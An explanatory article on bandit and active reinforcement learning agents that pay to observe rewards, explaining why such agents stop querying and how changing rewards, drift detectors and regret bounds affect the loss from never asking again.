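# When an agent has stopped asking for rewards and the rewards change

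## Why an agent stops asking for rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Its simplest case is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of $K$ actions (the "arms") and receives a reward that varies randomly around that action's average. The agent does not know these averages, so it has to learn about them by trying the actions, including poor ones that give less reward on average than a better action would have.

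In the standard bandit problem, the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. That suits an advertising system that counts clicks, but it is a poor fit for tasks in which somebody has to determine the reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, imagine a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 trials, the average results of the two treatments are almost equal. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but the standard problem does not include that cost. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, raise the same difficulty for content moderation and for chatbots, where only a human assessor can tell whether an answer was good.

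Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2016, put the cost into the problem. In active reinforcement learning the agent makes two choices in each round: which action to take, and whether to observe its reward. Observing is a query, and each query has a fixed price $c > 0$, the query cost. An agent that skips the query still gets the reward, in the sense that it counts towards the total, but does not learn what it was. Over a run of $n$ rounds the agent tries to keep its expected regret low:

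$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent queries in that round and 0 otherwise. Even a query about the best action adds $c$ to the regret, so an agent that queries in every round has a regret of at least $cn$. This is linear regret, meaning that the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run and the average loss per round never shrinks. In the bandit experiments of Krueger and colleagues, a reward is either 0 or 1 and $c$ is 2 or 50, so a single query loses more than any round can return.

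The agent can only query the action it has just taken. This restriction makes sense when the human judge can see features of the situation that the agent cannot. It also means that to learn anything about an action it has rejected, the agent has to both take that action again and give up $c$ to query it.

The same set-up extends to problems in which actions also move the agent between states. The agent always sees which state it is in, but incurs a penalty each time it asks to see a reward. Some queries are pointless however small the penalty. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for reaching that position could not change any decision.

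### What a query is worth

Whether to pay depends on the value of information, a notion from decision theory. It is the utility the agent can expect if it decides after hearing the answer, minus the utility it can expect if it decides now. For a belief $b$, a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, and actions $a$ with utility $u(a)$,

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid b, y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid b]$$

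The agent should ask for the reward if this exceeds $c$. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the rule to language-model agents that can ask a person clarifying questions. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and goes ahead without asking if no question's value exceeds its cost.

Whether a query is worth making depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose the agent knows that action A gives a reward of exactly 0.6 every round. Action B also gives a constant reward, but the agent does not know whether it is 0.9, which has probability 1/4, or 0.3, which has probability 3/4. B's expected reward is 0.45, so an agent that cannot find out more takes A. Taking B once and querying its reward would tell the agent which value is correct. Doing so lowers the agent's expected total by $c$ for the query and by 0.15 for taking B instead of A that round. There is a 1/4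 chance that the agent then gains 0.3 in every later round, so the expected gain is 0.075 per round. If $c = 3$, the query is worth making only when more than 42 rounds follow it.

Real rewards are noisy, which makes the calculation harder. An agent that has seen A succeed 30 times out of 50 and B 20 times out of 50 will still prefer A after one more query of B, whatever the result. That query is worth nothing on its own, so a rule that looks only one step ahead stops too early, as Krueger and colleagues point out. The agent has to estimate the value of a whole series of queries.

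### The stopping argument

The earlier agent, which knows that A yields 0.6 but is unsure about B, declines to query with 40 rounds left. In the next round, its knowledge and the query cost $c$ are the same, but it has one fewer round in which to benefit from a good answer, so querying is still not worth the cost. This is a simplified version of the argument by Krueger and colleagues, who conclude that the optimal strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then stop altogether. An agent that learns for a time and then commits to what it has learned is a query-stopping agent. The action it settles on is the incumbent, and any action it has rejected is a challenger.

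Tucker and colleagues reach the same behaviour in a different way. Suppose a deterministic rule uses only past observations to decide whether to query, and no new context arrives from outside. Once the rule decides against querying, the agent observes nothing, so the rule has the same input in the next round and gives the same answer, and the agent never queries again. This happens whether or not the rule is optimal, so a designer could cause a permanent stop without ever having considered whether the rewards are fixed. Querying can resume only if the rule also depends on something else, such as a clock or a situation the agent has not met.

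*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) has since turned the informal argument into a theorem. For every policy, however it mixes rounds with and without queries, there is a two-phase policy that does at least as well. The two-phase policy queries in every round up to some point, then repeats a single action without querying. In the proof, the agent constructs this policy by simulating the original one. When the simulated policy queries, the agent makes that query in the next real round. When it doesn't, the agent records the chosen action without using a real round, so all the real queries come first. The agent then picks one of the recorded actions at random and repeats it for the rest of the run. On average, this loses exactly as much as taking all the recorded actions would have.

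The construction works only if the timing of a query doesn't matter. A query that the original policy would have made in round 800 may now happen in round 30. If the average rewards are fixed, the answer has the same distribution in both rounds. But if B improves in round 500, the early query returns the old reward, and the agent commits to A on evidence that was correct when it was collected. Schur and colleagues state that the proof assumes stationary rewards. In the original formulation, Krueger and colleagues also assume that each action's reward comes from a "time-independent distribution".

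If rewards can change, the stopping argument fails at its first step. An agent that skips a query is not in the same position in the next round, because its information about B is one round older. Suppose a query has shown that B's reward is 0.3. If rewards are fixed, another query about B has no value, however many rounds remain. If B's reward might change at any time, the chance that it now exceeds A's grows as rounds pass without a query, and the value of a query can rise even though fewer rounds remain. A query rule can account for such changes, but one derived from the stopping argument has no term for them.

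The argument also assumes a known horizon and a constant price per query. If an operator extends the run or evaluations become cheaper, a query that the agent was right to skip may become worth making, even though no reward has changed. These cases are easier to handle than a change in rewards because whoever extends the run or lowers the price knows about it and can restart the calculation, whereas a reward can change without anyone telling the agent.

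### The mind-changing cost heuristic

The agent should stop asking for rewards at some point, but it still has to work out when. If rewards are 0 or 1, it can in principle find the exact answer by dynamic programming over every belief it might come to hold. However, with $K$ actions and $n$ rounds, the number of belief states grows like $n^{2K}$, which is on the order of $10^{16}$ for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

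Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent queries if and only if

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}_n(\hat{\imath})$$

The $\hat{m}$ on the left estimates how many queries in a row it would take to bring the estimated average of the second-best action level with that of the best. The left side is thus the query cost of changing which action the agent favours. The right side is the regret the agent expects if it commits to its current favourite $\hat{\imath}$ now and never queries again, times a tuning constant $\alpha$. While the inequality holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the actions and the agent queries their rewards. As soon as the inequality fails, the agent commits to the favourite for all remaining rounds.

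For $\hat{m}$ they use

$$\hat{m} = \max\left\{1, \left\lceil 2\min_i \left((T_i+1)\,\hat{\Delta}_i\right)^2\right\rceil\right\}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of observations of action $i$ and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ its estimated shortfall from the best. The square makes minds expensive to change as evidence accumulates. Take two actions whose estimates lie 0.2 apart, a query cost of 2, a horizon of 10,000 and $\alpha = 1$. After 9 observations of each action, $\hat{m}$ is 8, so changing the agent's mind would cost about 16. The expected regret of committing is roughly 170 (by a normal approximation, starting from a uniform prior), and the agent keeps querying. After 49 observations of each, $\hat{m}$ is 200 and the price is 400, while the expected regret of committing has dropped to 6 or 7. The agent stops.

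Checking the inequality again after the agent has stopped would not change its decision. With no new observations, the left side stays at 400 while the right side shrinks as the rounds run out. The heuristic's calculation follows the stopping argument, including its assumption that rewards are fixed. It estimates the regret of committing as if the agent's beliefs in round 100 will be just as accurate in round 9,000. If a challenger becomes better than the agent's choice after the stop, the agent loses the difference between their rewards in every round until the run ends or the rewards change again.

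The heuristic has a mixed record at timing the stop when rewards are fixed. In the bandit experiments of Krueger and colleagues, over 10,000 rounds, it never quite beat the best competing method, but it held up better when the query cost changed, and the choice of $\alpha$ mattered little. Schulze and Evans tried a version for problems with several states, with a hand-tuned number in place of $\hat{m}$. When poorly tuned, it queried far too much. Even when it was tuned separately for each class of problem, its return averaged 48.5 on 25 small random problems, against 55.7 for an agent that simply queried each action in each state the first $N$ times.

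### Measuring loss when the averages move

Once the averages can change, no single $\mu^*$ describes the best action over a whole run. One could compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, but that is a weak standard. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, note that the best fixed action can itself fall behind by an amount that grows linearly with the length of the run. They compare the agent instead with an oracle that takes the best action of each round. The reward lost against this oracle is the dynamic regret. Most work on changing rewards lets the agent see its rewards for free, so for an agent that pays, the query cost has to go back into the formula:

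$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu_t^* - \mu_t(A_t) + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

where $\mu_t(A_t)$ is the average reward, in round $t$, of the action the agent takes, and $\mu_t^*$ is the highest average available in that round.

There are two standard models of how rewards change. In the first, used by Garivier and Moulines (2008) in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, the actions' average rewards stay constant for long periods and jump at a few rounds the agent does not know in advance. These rounds are called change points, and their number measures how unstable the problem is. The model suits abrupt changes, such as a person moving house or a company replacing its content policy overnight. Garivier and Moulines add in a footnote that an action's rewards may change while nobody is taking that action. An agent that has stopped asking for rewards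 can't see another action improve, and unlike an agent with free feedback, it also can't see its current action get worse.

Tastes that drift a little every week do not fit the change-point model well. Besbes and colleagues put no limit on the number of changes and limit their total size instead. In each step from one round to the next, take the largest movement of any action's average. The sum of these movements over the run must not exceed the variation budget $V_T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds:

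$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{k}\left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V_T$$

A single jump from 0.4 to 0.9 uses 0.5 of the budget, and so does a rise of 0.0005 per round over 1,000 rounds, although detecting one is a very different problem from detecting the other. If the budget grows in proportion to the length of the run, every policy has linear regret in the worst case, even with free feedback.

Variation budgets are still used. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, combines one with a second budget for the noise in the rewards, and finds that when noise is low, an agent needs fewer samples to estimate averages but must still monitor actions that may improve while unobserved. An agent that asks a very reliable human judge for rewards therefore needs fewer queries per check, but it still has to check.

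Dynamic regret can be too harsh a standard because it compares an agent with an oracle that knows things no agent could find out. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two actions. The first has an average reward of 0.8. The second has an average reward of either 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin flip each round. The oracle sees the coin and earns an average of 0.9 per round. An agent that can't see the coin does best by always taking the first action, so even the best agent's dynamic regret grows by 0.1 per round. Linear dynamic regret therefore counts against a query rule only if another rule, with the same cost per query, could have kept up with the changes.

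## Finding out what can change and what the agent can notice without asking

Whether any query rule could have kept up with a change depends on what the agent can observe. After it stops querying, the agent still sees the states it passes through. Some changes alter these observations, while others have no effect on them.

Consider a program that answers customers' questions for a software company. Each question is a state, and the program can reply with a short answer or with step-by-step instructions. It can also pay for a human assessor to score the reply it has just sent. After some weeks of queries it found that short answers scored higher, and it stopped asking. Short answers are now the incumbent and step-by-step instructions the challenger. Several things can happen next:

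- The incumbent's reward falls. A software update makes many of the short answers out of date.
- The challenger's reward rises. The company rewrites its instructions, and they are now better than the short answers.
- New states appear. Customers start asking about a product the program has never dealt with.
- The environment responds differently to actions. Customers who used to leave after a short answer now write back with a second question.
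- The people giving rewards change. A stricter assessor takes over, or two assessors with different standards take turns.

### Concept drift and covariate shift

Research on data streams classifies changes by which probability distribution shifts. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label or the reward, their joint distribution in round $t$ is $p_t(x, y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change.

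Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that rates the sentiment of tweets. As popular topics come and go, the tweets contain words the program has rarely seen, but a single predictor could rate the tweets on every topic correctly.

Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so that the same input now has a different correct label or reward. The outdated short answers are an example, because the same reply to the same question now earns a lower score. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any lasting change in the data. It calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ real drift and a change in $p(x)$ virtual drift.

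An agent that chooses between actions faces a separate reward distribution $p(r \mid x, a)$ for each action $a$, so concept drift can affect one action and leave the others alone. Whether a change is concept drift also depends on what the agent can see. Suppose more of the company's customers are now beginners, but their questions look the same as before. An assessor who can see the customers' accounts gives short answers lower scores when the customer is a beginner. Only the mix of customers has changed, which would be covariate shift for an agent that could see the accounts but is concept drift for one that sees only the questions.

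Changes also differ in their timing, and Lukats and colleagues give examples of four kinds. An abrupt change is a jump at a change point, as when a dike breaks. In a gradual change, the old and new conditions coexist for a while, as when one coronavirus variant replaces another. An incremental change is a smooth transition, such as the change in temperature over a year. A recurring change brings back earlier conditions, as the cycle of day and night does.

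How much a query reveals depends on the timing of the change. After an abrupt change, every query returns a reward from the new conditions, but early in a gradual change, most queries still return rewards from the old ones, so a few queries can easily miss the change. If old conditions recur, an agent that has discarded its estimates for them has to query again to relearn them.

### What reveals each change

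| Change | What the agent sees without paying | What it has to query |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent's reward falls | Nothing, unless people react in a way the agent can see | The incumbent, which it is taking anyway |
| A challenger's reward rises | Nothing | The challenger, which it has to take first |
| New states appear | The states, but not the rewards in them | Actions in the new states |
| The environment responds differently | Different next states, for the actions it takes | Nothing, if it already knows the rewards it can now reach |
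| The judges change or become inconsistent | Nothing, unless someone tells it who is judging | Both incumbent and challenger, several times |

A change in how the environment responds often takes the fewest queries to handle. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent learns which state follows which action without querying. A delivery robot finds out that a corridor is blocked when it tries to drive through, and it can plan a new route using the rewards it has already learned. It only needs to query if the new route leads through states whose rewards it doesn't know. But it learns nothing about corridors it no longer uses, so it can miss a shortcut that opens up elsewhere.

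A change of assessor can mislead an agent that queries only its usual action. Suppose a stricter assessor takes 0.1 off every score. The agent sees the score for its usual action fall, but that action is still the best, and switching would lose reward. The agent can find out that an alternative's scores have fallen too only by querying the alternative. When two assessors with different standards take turns, the scores look noisier than before, and the agent needs repeated queries in similar situations to distinguish their disagreement from a real change. An operator can avoid many of these queries by telling the agent which assessor is on duty.

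### Two worlds the agent cannot tell apart

The argument for the first two rows of the table compares two worlds with the same states and transitions. Rewards never change in world 0, but in world 1 they change in round $\nu$, after the agent has stopped querying. Let $H_t$ be everything the agent has observed by round $t$, with a blank for each reward it did not query.

Up to round $\nu$ the two worlds are identical, so $H_\nu$ has the same distribution in both. The agent chooses its next action from $H_\nu$, the environment produces the next state by the same rule in both worlds, and the unqueried reward adds another blank. $H_{\nu+1}$ therefore has the same distribution in both worlds as well. Repeating this step for every later round gives

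$$P_0(\text{alarm by round } t) = P_1(\text{alarm by round } t)$$

for any alarm that depends only on what the agent has observed. An alarm that catches 90% of real changes within some period also goes off in 90% of such periods when nothing has changed. More computing power or a more capable model does not help, because the information isn't in the data.

Often the inputs shift a little at the same time as the rewards. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound for this case. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the inputs in the two worlds, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the worlds give to the same event. A detector that works from the inputs has a balanced accuracy, averaged over the two worlds, of at most

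$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \delta)$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the detector does no better than a coin flip. If $\delta$ is 0.1, it is right at most 55% of the time. The bound also covers monitors that accumulate evidence over many rounds, if $\delta$ is measured between whole sequences of inputs. A long sequence can therefore reveal a small, persistent shift in the inputs, but not a change that doesn't affect the inputs.

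An agent can query and still miss a change if it queries the wrong action. In the earlier example, action A gives 0.6 every round, B gives 0.3, and each query subtracts 3 from the agent's total reward. If A falls to 0.1, a single query about A reveals it. But if B rises to 0.9, queries about A still return 0.6, however many the agent makes. To find out whether B has improved, the agent has to take B and query it. If B has not improved, this lowers the agent's total by 3.3 (3 for the query plus 0.3 for taking the worse action). With more actions, the agent has to check each alternative to A separately, unless it knows that their rewards change together.

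The argument leaves an agent two ways to detect that rewards have changed. It can query on a schedule, which requires no sign of change because the agent asks equally often in both worlds. It can also look for signs, such as complaints, that people's opinions have affected the states it sees. If they have, the transitions differ between the two worlds.

### The agent's own uncertainty

Most measures of uncertainty describe how much data the agent has, on the assumption that old data are still valid. This is a problem for the obvious rule of querying when the agent is unsure.

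The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, called QuFUR, shows this clearly. It predicts a number from each input $x_t$ and can pay to see the correct answer. It does so with probability $\min\{1, \alpha\Delta_t\}$, where $\alpha$ sets how readily it queries and $\Delta_t$ is its uncertainty:

$$\Delta_t = \tilde{\eta}^2 \min\{1,\; x_t^\top M_t^{-1} x_t\}, \qquad M_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{Q}_t} x_i x_i^\top$$

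Here $\mathcal{Q}_t$ is the set of earlier rounds in which it queried, $\tilde{\eta}$ depends on the noise and $\lambda$ is a constant. The less an input resembles those it has queried before, the larger $\Delta_t$ is. This works well under covariate shift, when the kinds of input change over time. With equal labelling budgets, QuFUR had lower regret than uniform querying on language and image data with such shifts.

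The formula for $\Delta_t$ does not include the labels, so the algorithm's uncertainty keeps falling even if every answer it receives contradicts its predictions. In the simplest case, with one input that always equals 1 and all the constants set to 1, the chance of a query is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of queries so far. After 10,000 rounds the algorithm has made about 140 queries, and the chance of another is about 0.7% per round, whether or not the correct answer has changed. Chen and colleagues assume that one fixed predictor is right throughout, so their guarantee does not cover changing rewards.

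*Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) describes the same weakness in classifiers. Programs that request labels only for uncertain cases concentrate on the boundary between classes and can miss a change further away, where the classifier is confident. Suppose a spam filter requests labels only for messages it rates between 40% and 60% likely to be spam, and it rates messages from the company's travel agency at 2%. If criminals take over the agency's account, the filter still rates its messages at 2% and never requests labels for them.

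Zliobaite and colleagues still used uncertainty to choose which cases to label, but they adjusted the threshold for what counts as uncertain to spread labelling over time. The program therefore keeps requesting labels even when its confidence is high on nearly every case. They also added randomness, so that some labels go to cases the classifier handles with high confidence. In their experiments, the resulting strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere in the range of inputs. A related design, split sampling, divides the stream in two, labels one part by uncertainty and the other at random, and uses the random part to look for concept drift. Zhang, Cao and colleagues later combined split sampling with a different measure of uncertainty.

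Random labelling would solve the spam filter's problem with fairly few labels. If the travel agency sends 200 messages a day and the filter requests labels for a random 1% of them, it has an 87% chance of checking at least one on the first day. This works only partly for an agent that has to request rewards, because a classifier learns the right answer from a label, even if it had rejected that answer, while the agent learns from a reward only how good its own action was. Random queries about the incumbent can therefore detect a fall in its reward, but the agent must also choose some actions at random, or on a schedule, to find a challenger that has improved.

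Sanderink tested whether combining many estimates of uncertainty would give a better warning. The main test used a model that ranks up to 100 US shares and a second model that predicts how wrong each ranking will be. The predictions were useful for individual shares. But when Sanderink pooled them to separate the ranking model's good days from its bad ones, they reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad day a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. An index based mainly on the accuracy of past rankings reached 0.72.

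A second test, on images, separates the two kinds of change more clearly. With 10,000 images at a time, pooled uncertainty detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance level. The share data come from a historical simulation on one group of companies, and share prices show the outcome after a delay, without a query, whereas an agent that has stopped querying never sees it. An assistant that asks only when unsure would likewise miss a change in its user's preferences if the change didn't make it less sure.

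### Detectors that need few labels or none

Detectors that work without labels usually compare a window of recent inputs with an older window and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. Companies are keen to have such methods because labels often arrive late or cost too much. For example, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at American Express using statistical process control, a family of methods first used to monitor factories.

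How well these methods work depends almost entirely on the kind of change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real data streams, with changes inserted at known points. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, came first on every stream when the researchers abruptly shuffled the input features. When they gave the members of one class the label of another, its average rank was 13.1. The best detector on that task, SEED, had an average rank of 1.1, but it tracks the classifier's errors and so needs the correct label for every item. For an agent, that would mean continuing to ask for rewards. Most detectors also did worse when the change was gradual.

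*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that pure concept drift produced exactly zero change in every indirect measure, in every time window and in both areas tested. The two-worlds argument predicts this result, so improving a detector of the same type would not have helped.

Input monitors also raise alarms about changes that do no harm. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) took a model trained to predict incomes in California and applied it elsewhere. Average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, yet the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An input monitor would have detected both shifts but could not have distinguished the harmful one.

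In Cao's solution, the program tracks the average input in each block of rounds. If a block looks unusual, the program requests every label in the next block and raises an alarm if a test on those labels indicates that the error rate has passed a safety limit. Cao tested this trigger with normal labelling rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. When a harmful change also shifted the inputs, the program raised an alarm after about 840 to 2,230 rounds on average. The best of three methods that did not use the inputs took between 3.4 and 19.5 times as long, and the gap widened as the labelling rate fell.

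The results reverse when only the labels change. In the hardest setting, a travel-time task with a labelling rate of 0.2%, the trigger raised no alarm in any of 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 rounds after the change. A method that kept sampling labels regardless of the inputs failed in 2 runs, and a hybrid that split its labelling budget equally between the two approaches failed in 49. The hybrid was almost as fast as the trigger when the inputs did shift, so it is the safer choice when a designer does not know which kind of change to expect.

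Cao also proves that inputs the program sees without asking cannot remove this weakness. If a program requests labels at an average rate $b$, then in the worst case it waits about $1/b$ rounds for its first label after a change, on top of the time it needs to gather evidence. For instance, a program that requests one label every 100 rounds may wait 99 rounds for the next. Inputs can shorten the wait if they shift along with the labels. If they don't, the wait applies to every rule, however it uses the inputs. A query-stopping agent has $b = 0$, so its wait never ends.

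A trigger can also request a very large number of labels. In Washington, where the model had improved, the trigger requested about 99.8% of all labels. Its limit applied only to normal conditions, and nothing restricted its requests after a harmless shift. A designer who uses such a trigger should cap the queries it can cause, or have the agent accept the new inputs as normal once enough labels show they are harmless. Cao tried a version of the second idea, and it reduced labelling in Washington once the program had adapted.

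*WISE-ATTA* (2026) limits a program's label requests to a fixed share of batches. The program requests exactly one label in each batch it selects. It uses its budget to decide when to make a request, and signs of drift to choose which item in the batch to label.

Cao's method, like the error-tracking detectors, monitors how well the current model performs. An improvement in an alternative doesn't trigger any of these methods, because the current model's error rate stays the same. An agent can use them to detect when its current choice has become worse.

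### Complaints and other indirect signs

People often react to a bad action even when nobody asks them to score it. They complain, undo the action, rephrase the request, or stop using the agent. If the agent can see these reactions, it can use them as evidence about rewards without asking. In the software company example, outdated short answers might double the share of customers who write back.

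But the same signs have other causes. A new product or a billing error can bring in more complaints while the answers are as good as ever. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the incumbent's reward has fallen this week. A rise in complaints has an 80% chance of following such a fall, and a 20% chance of happening anyway. If complaints rise, the probability of a fall is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

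More than four out of five such warnings are false, so a warning is a poor reason to switch actions, though it may justify a query.

Complaints can even mislead the agent when they come from people who don't give the rewards. A content moderation system that starts to enforce a new policy correctly may get more appeals from users and higher scores from its assessors. Fewer complaints may only mean that the most dissatisfied users have left.

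*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who deliberately preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while changing the fraud itself, so a monitor that tracks the profile detects nothing wrong. An agent could face a similar problem with users who have learned to word a request so that it looks routine.

Other apparent signs contain no information about rewards. Designers sometimes treat growing disagreement between two models as a warning. But if both models are fixed, their outputs depend only on the inputs. Their disagreement can reveal unusual inputs, but as Sanderink points out, it is no better than chance at detecting a change in outcomes alone.

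A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that all is well. In the example above, if complaints don't rise, the probability that the incumbent's reward has fallen drops from 5% to 1.3%. Suppose the agent would lose 0.3 per round after a fall, 1,000 rounds remain and a single query would reveal the fall. The query is then worth about 3.9, still more than a query cost of 3. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that no challenger has improved, because customers who receive only short answers can't know that the step-by-step instructions have become better.

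## Working out the loss from never asking again

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, each query deducts 1 from the agent's total, and the run has 10,000 rounds. These averages and the run length match those for the two best actions in one of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. In the first 200 rounds the agent takes each action 100 times and queries every reward. It then settles on A and never queries again. The chance that B looks at least as good as A after these trials is only about 0.2%. If rewards stay fixed, the agent's regret for the whole run is about 220, made up of 200 for the queries and 20 for the 100 rounds in which it took B.

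Now suppose that A's probability of success drops to 0.3 after round 2,000. B still succeeds half the time, so the agent loses 0.2 in every round it stays with A, or 1,600 over 8,000 rounds. Its rewards fall by twice that amount, but half of the fall was unavoidable because no action succeeds 70% of the time any more.

The loss grows with the length of the run. In a run of 20,000 rounds, the agent loses 3,200 if A falls at the same relative point, after round 4,000, and 3,600 if A still falls after round 2,000. This is linear regret, since every extra round after A falls adds 0.2 to the loss. Over the original 10,000 rounds, an agent that always took B, without learning anything, would collect 5,000 on average, while one that always took A would collect 3,800.

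An agent that queries in every round incurs 10,000 in query fees alone, more than five times the stopped agent's total regret of 1,820 (the initial 220 plus 1,600). Regret grows linearly in both cases, so a designer choosing between them has to compare the slopes, which are 1 per round for constant querying and 0.2 per round for staying with A after its fall.

### The best an agent can do without feedback

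The agent in the example never leaves A. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning to switch to B at some point as a precaution would not avoid linear loss, though it might do better than staying with A. The paper studies assistants that keep notes on a user's preferences, such as a favourite drink, and can be corrected after a wrong action. Proposition 1 concerns an assistant that never uses these corrections, so it is in the same position as an agent that has stopped querying. The proposition also assumes that the assistant's notes leave it in no doubt about what to do, so it never asks a question before acting.

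The proof counts the mistakes the assistant makes over $T$ rounds of choosing between two actions. The first action is correct before round $\tau$ and the second is correct from round $\tau$ on, where $\tau$ is equally likely to be any of the $T$ rounds. The assistant's instructions and observations are the same for every value of $\tau$, so, as in the two-worlds argument, its choice in round $t$ can't depend on whether the switch has already happened.

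If the assistant takes the first action in round $t$, it is wrong when $\tau \le t$, which has probability $t/T$. If it takes the second, it is wrong when $\tau > t$, which has probability $(T-t)/T$. Its chance of a mistake is at least the smaller of the two, so the expected number of mistakes over the run is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\min(t,\,T-t)}{T} \approx \frac{T}{4}$$

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a random plan is a mixture of fixed plans, each of which makes at least $T/4$ mistakes on average over switch times. Any given plan must therefore have at least one switch time for which its expected number of mistakes is at least $T/4$.

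The best blind plan takes the first action for half the run and the second action for the rest. In a run of 10,000 rounds, its chance of being wrong is 20% in round 2,000, 50% in round 5,000 and 20% again in round 8,000. On average it is wrong in a quarter of the rounds. In the running example, each mistake loses 0.2 both before and after A's reward falls, so 2,500 mistakes lose 500. An agent that stays with A throughout is wrong in half the rounds on average and loses 1,000.

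Switching halfway is a good plan only if a change is likely. Suppose there is just a 10% chance that A falls, at a random point in the run. Staying with A then loses 100 on average, while switching to B halfway loses 950, mostly because A is usually still the better action. If the chance of a fall is 50% or less, staying with A is the best blind plan in every round. Its expected loss is smaller than before but still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

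The agent could save some queries for later. Suppose it sometimes checks A by querying it in 20 successive rounds, and switches to B if fewer than 10 succeed. If A has fallen to 0.3, the agent has a 95% chance of switching. If A is still at 0.7, it has a 1.7% chance of switching by mistake. Nine evenly spaced checks divide the run into ten intervals of 1,000 rounds, so on average the agent stays with A for about 500 rounds after the fall and loses about 100. With the same nine checks in a run of 20,000 rounds, it loses about 200. The loss is much smaller than without checks, but it still grows linearly with the length of the run.

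Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove a general version of this result. Their agent has a fixed allowance of $Q$ queries and doesn't pay for them individually. For any way of placing the queries, there are reward sequences within the variation budget $V_T$ for which

$$\text{dynamic regret} \ge C\,\frac{K^{1/3}\,V_T^{1/3}\,T}{Q^{1/3}}$$

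where $K$ is the number of actions and $C$ is a constant. If $Q$ stays fixed, the bound doubles when the run doubles, and halving it takes eight times as many queries. In the cases behind the proof, the best action changes at regular intervals and the agent has to identify it again each time. If it queries heavily in the early intervals, it has no queries left for later ones, and if it spreads them thinly, it can't identify the best action in any interval.

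The number of queries must therefore grow with the run to avoid linear loss, though it can grow more slowly than the run. When $Q$ equals $T$, the bound reduces to the rate that Besbes and colleagues proved for free feedback, which is proportional to $T^{2/3}$ if the variation budget is fixed. The fall in A's reward uses 0.4 of that budget however long the run is. The linear loss in the example therefore comes from the agent's decision to stop asking, and other rules could avoid it.

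### Recovering after the first mistake

Proposition 1 also has a converse. If preferences switch at most $S$ times, an assistant that updates its notes at the first mistake after each switch makes at most $S$ mistakes. In the running example, an agent that could do this would lose 0.2 after A's fall instead of 1,600.

This depends on the strong assumption that whenever the assistant acts wrongly, the user's correction contains enough information to identify the right action, and the assistant receives it without giving up anything in return. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not explicitly handle mistaken feedback, for example from a confused user.

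An agent that has to query to see its rewards usually can't meet this condition. It doesn't see a failure in rounds when it doesn't query, and a failure it does see may be due to chance, since A failed 30% of the time before its fall. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that A has fallen, one failure raises this to only 2.3%. The agent also has to know from earlier queries that B is better than the fallen A, because a failure of A gives no information about B.

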